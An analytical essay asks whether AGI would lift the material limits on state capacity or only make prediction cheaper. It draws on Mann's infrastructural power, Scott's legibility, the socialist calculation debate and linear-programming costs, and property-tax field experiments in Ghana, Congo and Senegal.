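# Would AGI remove the physical limits on state power, or only make prediction cheaper?

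## What limits a state, and where prediction comes in

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory. A parliament can quickly ban the burning of crop stubble, but enforcing the ban in a distant province depends on inspectors, roads, courts and money. States fail to carry out decisions partly because officials often do not know who lives where, what people earn or which lorry carries contraband. Material limits account for much of the rest of the failure. These are limits that people, equipment, energy, goods, money or distance place on what a state can do, and they would remain even if officials knew everything.

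Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all human mental work at least as well as people do. Such a system would reduce a state's ignorance. Researchers disagree about whether it would also lift the material limits on the state's power or only make it cheaper to gather data and predict.

The definition of AGI covers only mental work. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set the bar at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and speed, and leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, speaks of "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this wording seems to exclude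 physical tasks such as locomotion. That omission may be a flaw in a theory of intelligence, but it is useful for a question about states, because an AI could meet the definition in full without changing how many vans the police own.

### Two kinds of state power

Much of the vocabulary here comes from the sociologist Michael Mann. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, pointed out that people mean two different things when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout the territory. Mann's image for the difference is a Red Queen who can have anyone beheaded at a shout, provided the person is at hand. Anyone out of her sight was fairly safe. The two kinds of power vary independently,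 which gives four rough types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (today's capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (Assyria, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

In Mann's account, despotic power has risen and fallen through history with no trend, while infrastructural power has grown over the long run. He listed four techniques that helped it grow: a division of labour co-ordinated by the centre, literacy, coinage with standard weights and measures, and faster movement of messages, people and resources. Literacy and standard measures are ways of handling information, while roads carry soldiers as well as letters. Mann grouped messages with transport, which suits a world where a letter moves at the pace of a horse. The telegraph had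 already allowed messages to travel separately from people and goods, and AI mainly affects the handling of messages.

Distance limits a state most when it relies on force. Mann noted that soldiers can control everyday behaviour only near their lines of communication, on land that yields enough surplus to support them. An army can still get tribute and outward obedience from people much farther away, because they fear a punitive expedition.

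Information and force also depend on each other. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) models effective statehood as a function S(C, F, A, L) of coercive control, fiscal capacity, administrative capability and legal credibility. Increasing any one of these raises S, and raises it more when the others are strong. This is an assumption of the model, not a measured result, but it is reasonable because courts achieve little when no one enforces their rulings. If it holds, better information greatly helps a state with a working police force and treasury but does little for a state with neither.

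### What a state can see

Officials have to find people before they can act on them, and for most of history they often could not. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott called the premodern state "partially blind" because its officials knew little about their subjects' wealth, land, harvests, whereabouts or even identity. He used the word "legibility" for how far officials can see a state's people and land in categories they can count and use. Surnames, land registers, censuses and standard measures increased legibility and made it easier to tax people, conscript them and prevent rebellion.

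Scott's essay *The Trouble with the View from Above*, published in the web magazine Cato Unbound in 2010, gives an example from Connecticut. The people of Durham call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while the people of Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other nearby towns also have Durham Roads. These names work for locals but wouldn't work for an ambulance dispatcher, so the road is Route 77 on state maps.

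Making a population legible has always taken effort. In 1427 the officials of Florence tried to record the name, wealth, residence, land and age of everyone under their rule. A third of households in the city gave a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, which roughly shows how far the Florentine administration reached. The survey failed, largely because the Tuscans understood its purpose and were slow to cooperate. To gather the information, officials already needed some of the reach it was supposed to give them. Later, French officials taxed houses by counting doors and windows as a quick proxy for size, and peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible.

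*Artificial intelligence and the state* (Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI changes the instruments states use to gather information, with a shift from surveys to sensors and from fixed variables to patterns. A camera can collect information about people who would not answer a survey, but somebody still has to buy, mount and maintain it.

### One arrest, step by step

Scott's essay also uses a scene from the film *Witness*. A detective is looking for an Amish boy who may have seen a murder. He knows the boy's surname, but many Amish families share the same few surnames, and none of the families is in the telephone directory. He makes no progress until the boy's mother helps him.

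In *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2016) divided every human activity into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcome. In their example of a visit to the doctor, the x-ray is data, the diagnosis is prediction, weighing the options is judgment and the treatment is action. The scheme fits an arrest equally well, for example when a court wants a man who has skipped his trial.

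- **Data:** his registered address, his phone's location, his card payments, pictures from station cameras.
- **Prediction:** he will be at his sister's flat on Thursday before eight.
- **Decision:** an official settles whether this man is worth a team on Thursday, when the team could go after somebody else, and whether the guess is good enough to break down a door.
- **Enforcement:** four officers, a van, fuel and an hour's drive, then a cell, guards on every shift, food and a slot in a courtroom.

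A state's information work consists of gathering, joining, sorting and interpreting data, and making predictions from it. Enforcement is the physical part of a state's action, such as arresting, collecting, delivering, striking or building. Governments have so far used AI mostly for information work. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) examined the US government's inventory of more than 1,000 of its own AI uses and found that most generated data, condensed it or supported an official's decision. The inventory did not yet include agents that complete varied and complex tasks on their own.

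Gans and colleagues treat AI as a fall in the price of prediction, much as semiconductors lowered the price of arithmetic. People first used cheap arithmetic for more accounting, then for tasks nobody had thought of as arithmetic, such as photography, which moved from chemistry to computation. When an input gets cheaper, the things it replaces lose value, as film chemicals did, and the things used with it gain value, as digital camera components did. In an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI*, Agrawal explained that when golf clubs get cheaper, people buy more clubs and then want more balls. Prediction's complements are data, human judgment and the things that take action.

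Suppose a police force with ten vans becomes able to locate a thousand fugitives. The shortage of vans hardly mattered when the police didn't know where to send them. Now it limits how many people they can arrest, so each van is more valuable than before.

The economists' account needs some adjustment for AGI, which by definition does judgment as well as prediction. Gans and colleagues expected human judgment to gain value, though they allowed that some judgment would turn into prediction. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) then presented a formal model in which prediction and judgment reinforce each other as long as judgment is not too difficult. AGI could in principle take over everything in the arrest up to the moment the van leaves the garage, and almost the only scarce part would then be enforcement.

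### Three routes to more power

Better prediction can free up labour. Suppose information work makes up a share s of the cost of an arrest, and AI makes that work free. The remaining cost is 1 − s, so a fixed budget buys at most 1/(1 − s) times as many arrests. That is 1.43 times as many if s is 30 per cent, and twice as many if s is 50 per cent. An agency would have to spend 90 per cent of its money on information work to get ten times as many. The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the AI costs nothing and that money saved on clerks can buy officers, vans and cells at the old price without delay. If the cells are full, the agency can make no extra arrests until someone builds more cells.

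Prediction can also help a state choose better targets. If one search in five succeeds, perfect targeting gives at most five times as many successes from the same number of searches. The real gain is usually smaller, because a successful search brings costs that a failed one does not. If detaining a person costs as much as one search, then at one success in five, each detainee costs five searches and one detention, or six units. Perfect targeting cuts that to two units, so the same budget yields three times as many detainees. The possible gain also depends on how poor the targeting was to begin with. Customs officers who find contraband in one container out of a thousand could find up to a thousand times as much per container opened, until they have found all the containers that hold it.

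The remaining option is to increase the supply of people, machines or materials, or to invent ways to need less of them. AI systems already screen millions of compounds for promising drugs, and similar work might lead to a cheaper battery or missile. Robots are the obvious option for a state short of workers. No formula sets an upper limit on these gains, but the time needed to build mines and factories slows them down.

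Freed labour and better targeting let a state get more from the same people and materials, up to a ceiling. A larger supply of people or materials, or an invention that reduces the need for them, raises the limit itself. Describing AI as "only" cheaper prediction does not imply that its effects will be small, because the savings multiply. If an agency cuts its costs by 30 per cent and goes from one success in five to five in five, it gets about seven times the results for the same money in the best case (1.43 × 5). An increase of that size in arrests, for example, would change life in most countries.

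Some historical evidence supports large effects. Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) cites work by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905. They used the fact that railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times to show that the federal bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to monitor distant officials. This is decent evidence that the ease of getting information affects the size of a state. But railways also carried the officials themselves, so part of the effect may have come from better transport.

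The ceilings are also limits on actions, whereas states get most of what they want through compliance. A driver who believes the speed camera works will slow down without an officer doing anything. Mann's distant provinces paid tribute for a similar reason. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, are sceptical about AI as a tool of repression, but they grant that rulers gain a "dictator's dividend" when people censor themselves because someone might be watching. They think the dividend is fragile, since fear can turn to anger once people see the system fail.

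Some enforcement is no longer physical. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled through stop signs, as it had learned to do from human drivers. Bullock and colleagues cite this as an example of "perfect enforcement", in which even minor breaches meet a consistent response. When a state wants to control something that already runs on a computer, it can enforce its rules through information work, without posting an officer at the junction. This applies to the bank account of the man at his sister's flat, but not to the man himself.

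### Three ways to be wrong

All of this supposes that the predictions are right. They can fail for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI model presents as fact. A model that summarises the fugitive's file might add an assault conviction that isn't in it. Anyone who compares the summary with the file can catch this. Hendrycks and colleagues count avoiding hallucinations among the abilities that make up general intelligence, so on their measure an AI that hallucinated freely would fall short of AGI.

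A false positive is a person or object that a system wrongly flags, such as a stranger whose face resembles the one the station camera is looking for. The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the target is in the population searched. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system with 99 per cent accuracy that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag 1 per cent of everybody else, about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flag in a thousand is therefore right.

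Even so, the system is a hundred times better than picking people at random, which would find a threat once in 100,000 tries. How useful that is depends on what happens to the people it flags. The list helps if an analyst can clear most of them with a glance at a file, but detaining all 10,000 would cause a crisis. Officials can demand stronger evidence before the system flags anyone, but then it will miss more of the real threats.

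At 99.999 per cent accuracy, the same scan would flag about ten innocent people. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. Their better argument is that such accuracy may be out of reach, because people under surveillance change their slang and leave their phones at home, so a model trained on last month's behaviour goes out of date.

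Their other reason is that the input data can be false or outdated. The register may still list the flat that the fugitive left in March, in which case even a flawless model will send the team to the wrong door. Some errors are deliberate. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe local officials who hide incidents when their superiors want stability and inflate threats when their superiors want vigilance. More intelligence can help spot inconsistencies between records, but often the only way to correct them is to send somebody to check, which takes people and time.

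### The two positions

The argument that AGI would free states from their material limits starts with what states have needed people for. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) lists labour to run the economy and administration, taxes, and military service. AGI would take over the mental part of that work. Bullock and colleagues expect artificial bureaucrats to handle most government tasks by default. They also expect models to analyse camera feeds continually, whereas today someone reviews the footage after a crime is reported. As more of life runs through software, states would need physical force for fewer tasks. The remaining material limits are also partly problems of knowledge. Countries have sunlight and iron ore, but they lack cheap designs for turning these into machines and enough skilled people to build and run the factories. The owners of an AI with expert abilities could make as many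 copies as their computers allowed, and those copies would work on increasing the supply of robots, weapons, energy and transport. On this view, the material limits on what cheaper prediction can achieve are real but temporary.

The opposing case is that AGI, however good, remains an information technology, and that a state which predicts well will run into its other limits sooner. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) classes AI with markets and bureaucracies as a means of compressing information. Bullock and colleagues themselves mention a tax department whose model correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but follow-up was slow and inconsistent because the department had no clear process for acting on the flags. The state's opponents can also use AI to build opaque financial structures or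 synthetic identities, in what Bullock and colleagues call a "legibility arms race". Mann's history of writing suggests that rulers rarely keep such techniques to themselves. Writing began among the scribes of Mesopotamian temple-storehouses, and within a couple of thousand years traders and small city-states that rivalled the empires were using it. Mines, factories and ports still limit how quickly new machine designs can be built and delivered. People who hold this view can accept that a state with AGI might make several times as many arrests and frighten many more people into obedience, but they expect it to keep running short of officers, fuel and cells.

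## Planning an economy by computer

In a centrally planned economy, the state owns the factories, trucks and fuel, and a planning office decides how to use them. If more data and computing could remove a material limit anywhere, they should do it here, because no private owner can refuse the office or hold out for a better price. Economists have argued since 1920 over whether such an office could work out a sensible plan. A small example shows what they disagree about and how much even a perfect plan could achieve.

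### A hundred truck-days

Suppose the office has 100 truck-days and 240 units of fuel. Each load it sends takes one truck-day. A load of food also takes two units of fuel, and the office values it at 3. A load of cement takes three units of fuel, and the office values it at 4. Finding the most valuable mix is a linear programme, because the total value, the truck-days used and the fuel used are all weighted sums of the numbers of loads. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed the method in the late 1930s to help industry decide how to use its machines.

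| Plan | Food loads | Cement loads | Left over | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only food | 100 | 0 | 40 fuel | 300 |
| Only cement | 0 | 80 | 20 truck-days | 320 |
| Best mix | 60 | 40 | nothing | 340 |
| Best plan after an invention cuts fuel use by a quarter | 0 | 100 | 15 fuel | 400 |

Without the invention, no plan can be worth more than 340. A food load is worth 3 and uses one truck-day and two units of fuel, while a cement load is worth 4 and uses one truck-day and three units of fuel. The value of any plan therefore equals the truck-days plus the units of fuel it uses. The office has only 100 truck-days and 240 units of fuel, and a perfect forecast would not change either amount.

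With one more truck-day, the office could carry 63 loads of food and 38 of cement, worth 341. With one more unit of fuel instead, it could carry 59 and 41, also worth 341. Either addition raises the total value by 1. Economists call this gain the resource's shadow price.

An economy's frontier is the best result that its resources and known methods allow. Planning can bring the office up to that frontier, and the invention moves it. The office must then change its plan, because the old mix would still yield 340 and leave 60 units of fuel unused. Once the office has switched to cement, extra fuel is worth nothing and an extra truck-day is worth 4, so a second invention that saved fuel would add nothing until someone built more trucks.

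### Where the numbers come from

The example assumes that the office already has the numbers it needs. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920) argued that a socialist state could never obtain some of them. He accepted that planners might know which consumer goods people wanted most, but doubted that they could value the goods used to make other goods, such as steel, machine tools and power. When the state owns all of these, nobody trades them, so they have no prices. Planners choosing between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine then have no common unit for adding up the costs of each.

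Shadow prices weaken this argument, because the office in the example can put a value on a truck-day without anyone ever having sold one. Mises allowed that an administration might value a machine by working out what people would lose without it, but he denied that it could express such values in one common unit. A linear programme does express them in a common unit, but planners must first give it a value for every final product and a list of all the methods of making it. The dispute then becomes whether planners could learn these things and do the calculations.

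The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a practical answer in 1936. The planning board would start with arbitrary prices for inputs, then raise a price whenever demand exceeded supply and lower it whenever supply exceeded demand. Managers of state firms would keep their costs down at those prices. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange called this method out of date. He now replied "so what's the trouble?" to critics who thought nobody could solve so many equations, saying that a computer would solve them in under a second. He regarded the market as a slow, pre-electronic computing device. He granted that some economic processes would be too complex for any computer, and he was content to leave those to the market.

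Lange's computer still needed data, and Friedrich Hayek had already argued that no central office could collect it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) wrote that the useful facts are scattered among people who each know a little about their own time and place, such as an idle machine, a half-empty ship or some surplus stock. Statistics lose these facts because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality. In the truck example, the office counts 100 truck-days, while the depot foreman knows that three of the trucks won't make it over the pass in winter.

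Hayek argued that prices let people respond to facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. He also thought that economic problems arise only because things change, so the "man on the spot" would have to keep adjusting a plan that was correct in January.

AI weakens this argument to some extent. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models a head office working with two local managers. As long as local knowledge stays in the managers' heads, total output is higher if they own their equipment, because ownership rewards them for learning more. Once AI can record that knowledge and pass it on, central ownership is certain to produce more if λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of that return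 the manager could get without the head office. If α is one half, the condition is met when joint direction multiplies the return by more than 2.5. The paper's real-world example is Walmart, whose analysts in Arkansas can use sales data to learn things about local demand and surplus stock that once only a shopkeeper knew.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters holds much of the unwritten knowledge, such as knowledge about marketing and supply chains. AI could make it available to the owner of a single restaurant, who would then no longer need to belong to a chain. He also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about command economies. That doubt seems right, because a firm can use a sensor to show anyone that a truck is half empty, but a planner has no record of what a family would give up for a warmer coat until the family has to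 choose.

### Can a computer do the sums?

Even if planners had all the data, they would still have to do the calculations. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, tried to show that this was already feasible. They estimated how long a mid-1980s supercomputer would take to work out the labour needed to make each product in an economy with 10 million products, including the labour needed to make its inputs, the inputs to those inputs, and so on.

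For 10 million products, the textbook method would take some 1.5 million years, because it needs about n³ calculations for n products. A method that starts from a guess and improves it about 20 times would take three years. But most products use only a tiny fraction of the others as inputs. If each one needs about 100 direct inputs, the computer can skip the unused inputs and finish in 17 minutes. The same method can also calculate how much of every product must be made to supply a chosen set of final goods. Cottrell and Cockshott admitted that their estimate left out the work of gathering the data.

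The statistician Cosma Shalizi objected in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) that this kind of calculation is the easy part, because Cockshott's method adds up the resources a plan needs once somebody has the plan. In the truck example, it would calculate that 60 loads of food and 40 of cement need 100 truck-days and 240 units of fuel, but it would not find those quantities of food and cement. The method also assumes a single fixed way of making each product, whereas planners have to choose between methods as well as products.

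Shalizi had estimated the cost of making those choices a few weeks earlier. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, used the best guarantee then known for solving a linear programme, a number of steps proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints and ε is the error that the planner will accept. If m grows in step with n, the work grows as n^3.5. A problem 1,000 times as large then takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps, because the error enters only through its logarithm.

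The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products. Commercial software in 2012 could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With only 1,000 places, there are 12 billion quantities to choose, and the solving time rises from one second to 30 billion seconds, or roughly 1,000 years.

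Newer solvers have made that figure largely out of date. Shalizi's formula is an upper bound for one family of methods, and he said that problems with a helpful structure might be quicker to solve. The newer methods take many steps that each need little computation, adjusting quantities in response to the current shadow prices and then prices in response to the resulting shortages. This is close to Lange's trial and error, done inside a computer. In *PDLP*, Applegate, Díaz and colleagues (2025) solved eight of eleven very large test problems this way, each within six days on one machine. A standard commercial solver of the older type solved three and ran out of memory on the rest.

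*Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck, September 2026) reports solving a problem with 13.6 billion variables, slightly more than Shalizi's 1,000-year plan had, in 32 minutes on 76 graphics processors. But it was an artificial shipping problem with only 34 goods, and nearly all its variables were possible routes from a factory to a warehouse. It had about 2 million constraints, while a plan that balanced supply and use for 12 million goods in 1,000 places would have some 12 billion, almost 6,000 times as many. The same solver failed on a physics problem with just 32 million variables, so the number of variables is a poor guide to how hard a problem is.

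Computing time is therefore a much weaker objection to planning than it was in 2012, though nobody has solved a problem structured like a whole economy. Real economies also have fixed costs, which linear programmes leave out. In Shalizi's example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway no matter how little the plane carries. No known method is guaranteed to find the best plan quickly when there are many such all-or-nothing choices.

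Somebody also has to choose the values. If the office in the truck example valued cement at 5 instead of 4, the best plan would be 80 loads of cement and no food at all. Kantorovich avoided choosing values by fixing the proportions of goods in advance and maximising the total, but then somebody has to choose the proportions. Shalizi suggests that citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but that officials would still make millions of value judgments while filling in the details. An AGI might guess quite well what people want, but when they want different things, it would need a rule for deciding between them, which data cannot supply.

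### What planners achieved

Soviet planners never tried anything like Kantorovich's optimal plan for the whole economy. They balanced the supply and use of goods on sheets of figures, largely by hand. *Optimizing things in the USSR* calls the results a trainwreck and cites a researcher who complained that he spent 90 per cent of his time cleaning data. The system ran a large industrial economy for decades, but its targets often rewarded the wrong thing. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) of Francis Spufford's novel *Red Plenty* points out that a factory judged by how many products it makes does better with ten million defective ones than with slightly fewer excellent ones. Yuri Maltsev, who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, gives another example in his 1990 foreword to Mises's essay. The state set a firm's planned profit as a percentage of its costs, so the firm earned more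 by spending more.

Chile tried something less ambitious under President Salvador Allende in the early 1970s. Project Cybersyn collected frequent reports from state factories and used statistics to flag unusual figures for managers. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the project's telex network to make better use of the trucks still running, but this did not increase the number of trucks. The military coup of 1973 ended the project. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) regards Cybersyn as an important model of feedback with human decision-makers, not as proof that anyone could optimise a national economy.

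No historical case tests this cleanly, so Fernández Salguero simulated an economy with 150 sectors and compared a planner with a market. The average welfare loss was 0.10 under the planner and 0.31 under the market. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from this because his design favours the planner. The planner has information about which inputs each sector needs, which the simulated firms don't use, and in one typical run about 41 per cent of sectors had no firm.

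### False reports

All these calculations depend on honest data. If the fuel depot in the truck example claims to have 300 units when it has 240, the office will order 100 loads of cement and expect a value of 400. The fuel will run out after 80 loads, which are worth 320, less than a plan based on the true figure would have achieved. If the depot hides 40 units to keep a reserve, the office will send only food, for a value of 300. A better solver would produce the same bad plans. Shalizi knows of no good mathematical remedy for people who lie to the planners.

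The worst case on record is China's Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise rapidly. In 1958 local officials competed to report record harvests, and the government announced a national grain crop of 375 million tonnes. The later official figure was about 200 million. The state took grain from the villages as though the reports were true, leaving many villagers without enough to eat. It also moved farm workers to other projects and continued to export grain. The resulting famine killed tens of millions of people.

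Better technology would help with part of this. A government can now estimate a harvest from satellite images without relying on village reports, and an AI could compare the estimate with rail shipments and mill records. But many people in 1958 knew the figures were false. Officials passed them upwards because their superiors rewarded high numbers and punished doubt. Independent measurement protects a plan only if leaders are willing to accept the results.

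### Walmart, Amazon and China's "AI+"

Supporters of planning can point to large companies that already do it well. *Big Tech is Soviet* summarises this argument, which Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski make in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019). Managers and software inside these companies allocate goods by command, on a scale that no planner of the 1950s could have handled. Amazon, for example, tracks nearly every item in its warehouses as it moves. On this view, the main thing the Soviet Union lacked was computers.

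These firms show that central planning can work across thousands of sites, but they rely on prices they did not have to calculate. Walmart knows what a truck costs because other firms are bidding for trucks, and it learns that it has ordered too many coats when customers leave them on the rack. Mises argued in 1920 that state and city enterprises could likewise keep sensible accounts because a market surrounded them. Profit also gives a company a single number to maximise, which a whole country does not have.

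A state could accept all this and still plan a great deal. It could keep shops and consumer prices, watch what sells, and plan heavy industry or transport around the results. Shalizi thinks changes in inventories can sometimes guide producers as well as prices do, and he expects planners to be able to handle a wider range of problems as computing power grows. The evidence supports this limited planning much better than a single plan for the whole economy.

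China's current policy is more modest still. The "AI+" guidelines that its State Council issued in August 2025 call for using AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. They aim for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. They present AI as a way to raise productivity and improve administration, but do not claim that it can calculate output and prices for the whole economy or that it should replace the markets that now set most Chinese prices.

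## Tax collection: field experiments on information and enforcement

Tax collection allows a cleaner test than economic planning does. A government can give a new tool to a randomly chosen half of its collectors and compare how much each half brings in. Property tax suits such tests well because houses don't move. When a state fails to tax them, either it doesn't know where they are and what they are worth, or it can't get the owners to pay.

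### Maps for collectors in Ghana

In Ghana, local governments levy the property tax and collectors carry paper bills from door to door. Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues surveyed all 216 local governments in 2017 and found that the average one delivered only 43 per cent of its bills (*Technology and Tax Capacity*, 2022). Only about a quarter of properties had an official address. One bill from Madina, a municipality in Greater Accra, gives the property's location as "Opposite Presec School". Owners paid about 30 per cent of the bills they received, and collectors' salaries came to 64 per cent of the tax collected.

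The trial ran in Madina for six weeks in 2021. Each of 56 collectors received about 135 paper bills for one small area and earned a commission of 8 per cent. Half of them, picked at random, also received a tablet with a digital map that guided them to each property.

Collectors without a tablet delivered 81 bills each on average and brought in 829 cedis, roughly $130. Those with a tablet delivered 27 per cent more bills and brought in 103 per cent more money. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few collectors, but a smaller pilot in 2019 produced similar increases (32 and 79 per cent).

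Collectors with tablets delivered more bills, but that explains only part of the extra money they collected. They also collected more per bill delivered, about 16 cedis compared with about 10 for collectors without tablets. The tablets did not improve residents' opinion of the local government, make residents fear its penalties more, or stop collectors from pocketing money.

Dzansi and colleagues think the main reason was time. Collectors without a tablet said each bill took an hour and a half, and they spent about 20 hours a week in the field. At that pace, delivering all 135 bills would have taken more than ten weeks. The tablet nearly halved the time per bill. Its users worked as many hours as the others but made more return visits, and they learned from these visits, not from the map, which owners had cash and were willing to pay. By the end, 54 per cent of tablet users said they had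 a good understanding of who could and would pay, against 17 per cent of the other collectors.

The tablet saved the collectors time, which they used to learn whom to target. In a model that Dzansi and colleagues fitted to the trial, the two effects together raise revenue by 51 per cent, compared with 26 per cent without the learning. The model explains only about half of the measured increase, so the exact split between the two effects is uncertain.

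Revenue doubled even though the municipality added no collectors and took no owner in the trial areas to court during the campaign. This is strong evidence that information can raise revenue without more enforcement. But the starting point was very low. In a survey after the campaign, 16 per cent of households in the areas without tablets said they had paid any property tax. The tablets raised this by about 4 percentage points, so four in five households still paid nothing. The number of bills also limits the gains from delivery, since a collector who delivers all 135 delivers only 67 per cent more than the 81 that collectors managed without help.

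The tablets also increased bribery. In areas without them, 14 per cent of households thought collectors would ask for unofficial payments or keep some of the tax, and the figure was 12 percentage points higher in areas with them. These figures rely on households' estimates because few people will admit to paying a bribe. The extra tax came mainly from better-off households, while the rise in bribery fell mostly on poorer ones. Collectors with more time and more knowledge of residents could use both for their own gain as well as for the municipality.

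### Enforcement and the tax rate in Kananga

The government of Kasaï-Central, a province of the Democratic Republic of Congo, could not have learned from better maps how much tax it could get people to pay. In 2018 it sent collectors to nearly every property in Kananga, the provincial capital, where the average household earned about $106 a month. Most owners owed a flat fee of about $2 a year, and owners of houses built from durable materials owed about $9. In *The State Capacity Ceiling on Tax Rates*, Bergeron, Tourek and Weigel (2024) studied 38,028 properties that the government had randomly assigned either the full fee or a reduced one. Hardly any owners knew they had received a discount.

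| Fee charged | Owners who paid | Revenue per property (Congolese francs) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fee | 5.6% | 217 |
| 17% less | 6.7% | 196 |
| 33% less | 10% | 253 |
| 50% less | 13% | 246 |

The government collected more by charging a third or a half less. (The dip at 17 per cent may be chance.) To find the best fee, Bergeron and colleagues fitted a straight line to the payments:

P = 0.202 − 0.152T

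Here T is the fee charged as a share of the full fee, and P is the share of owners who pay it. Revenue per owner is T × P, which is highest when T = 0.202 / (2 × 0.152), or about 0.66. Above about two-thirds of the full fee, raising the fee reduces revenue because too few owners pay it.

Stronger enforcement raises this revenue-maximising fee. Tax letters for 2,665 properties carried one of several randomly assigned messages. Some warned that refusing to pay could lead to an audit and investigation, and others said only that paying the tax was important. The revenue-maximising fee was 55 per cent of the full fee among owners who got the mild message and 78 per cent among those who got the warning, an increase of 41 per cent.

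The choice of collector mattered about as much. The government assigned 44 collectors to neighbourhoods at random, so Bergeron and colleagues could separate the effect of a collector's skill from that of the neighbourhood. Successful collectors visited more often and convinced more owners that they would be penalised for not paying. If average collectors replaced the weakest quarter, the fee that raises the most revenue would rise from 67 to 95 per cent of the full fee.

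Bergeron and colleagues predict that this replacement, together with the fee that suits it, would raise revenue by 77 per cent. If the government set the fee first and improved its collectors afterwards, the predicted gain would be 61 per cent. Nobody has tried either policy, and the predictions may be too high. Bergeron and colleagues assume that the right fee alone would add 32 per cent, but in the experiment, owners who received a one-third discount paid only 16 per cent more in total than owners charged the full fee. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of neighbourhoods, which may explain part of the gap.

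Replacing weak collectors is a gain in enforcement. A province can use data to identify them, but it still has to hire better ones and send them to people's doors. The warning letter is harder to classify. It costs no more than the mild letter, and its threat was largely empty because officials rarely pursued homeowners who didn't pay. But officials did lock shops and large rented properties that owed tax and post signs explaining why, which probably kept the threat believable.

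An AI could write a persuasive warning to every owner in the country for almost nothing. This supports the view that a state can get much of what it wants through information alone. But the experiment covered only one campaign, and owners who ignored the letter would have seen that nothing happened to them. Bergeron and colleagues also limit their conclusions to fragile states where few people pay formal taxes. There, a small change in beliefs can make a large proportional difference to revenue.

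### Valuing houses in Dakar

Senegal taxes property on the rent it earns or could earn, so the state needs a value for every house. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) tested two ways of setting these values during the first digital property census of Dakar, the capital. Field officials used their own judgment in 47 neighbourhoods, while an algorithm set the values in 47 others.

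The algorithm was a fairly simple statistical formula. Knebelmann and colleagues fitted it to 4,916 valuations by licensed property assessors, whom the government could not afford to send to every house. It relied mostly on the neighbourhood, the built area and the number of floors. One version also used 18 features that officials noted from the street, such as the condition of the fence. The other used no data from the officials, but it still needed the assessors' count of floors, which better satellite images could replace.

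On average, the officials' valuations were more than twice as far from the assessors' as those of the version that worked without them. The errors also favoured the rich, as the typical tax bills show when set against the assessors' values:

| Method of valuation | Tax rate, cheapest fifth of properties | Tax rate, most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|
| What the law requires | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Officials' judgment | 3.8% | 1.7% |
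| Algorithm with officials' notes | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Algorithm without officials' notes | 5.4% | 6.6% |

Officials undervalued expensive houses because they didn't know what such houses cost to rent. Those who were tenants themselves paid rents near the bottom of the city's range. Officials made the same mistake when Knebelmann and colleagues showed them photographs of houses and nobody could gain from a low answer, which counts against bribery as the explanation. They also often recorded the features of houses wrongly, so their notes made the algorithm less accurate. They valued the cheapest houses better than the algorithm, which tended to overvalue them by about a quarter.

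The more accurate values raised the total tax assessed by 68 per cent, but payments rose by only 15 per cent. The state billed about 5.3 billion CFA francs ($9.6 million) more and received about 79 million ($143,000) more, or 1.5 francs for every extra 100 billed.

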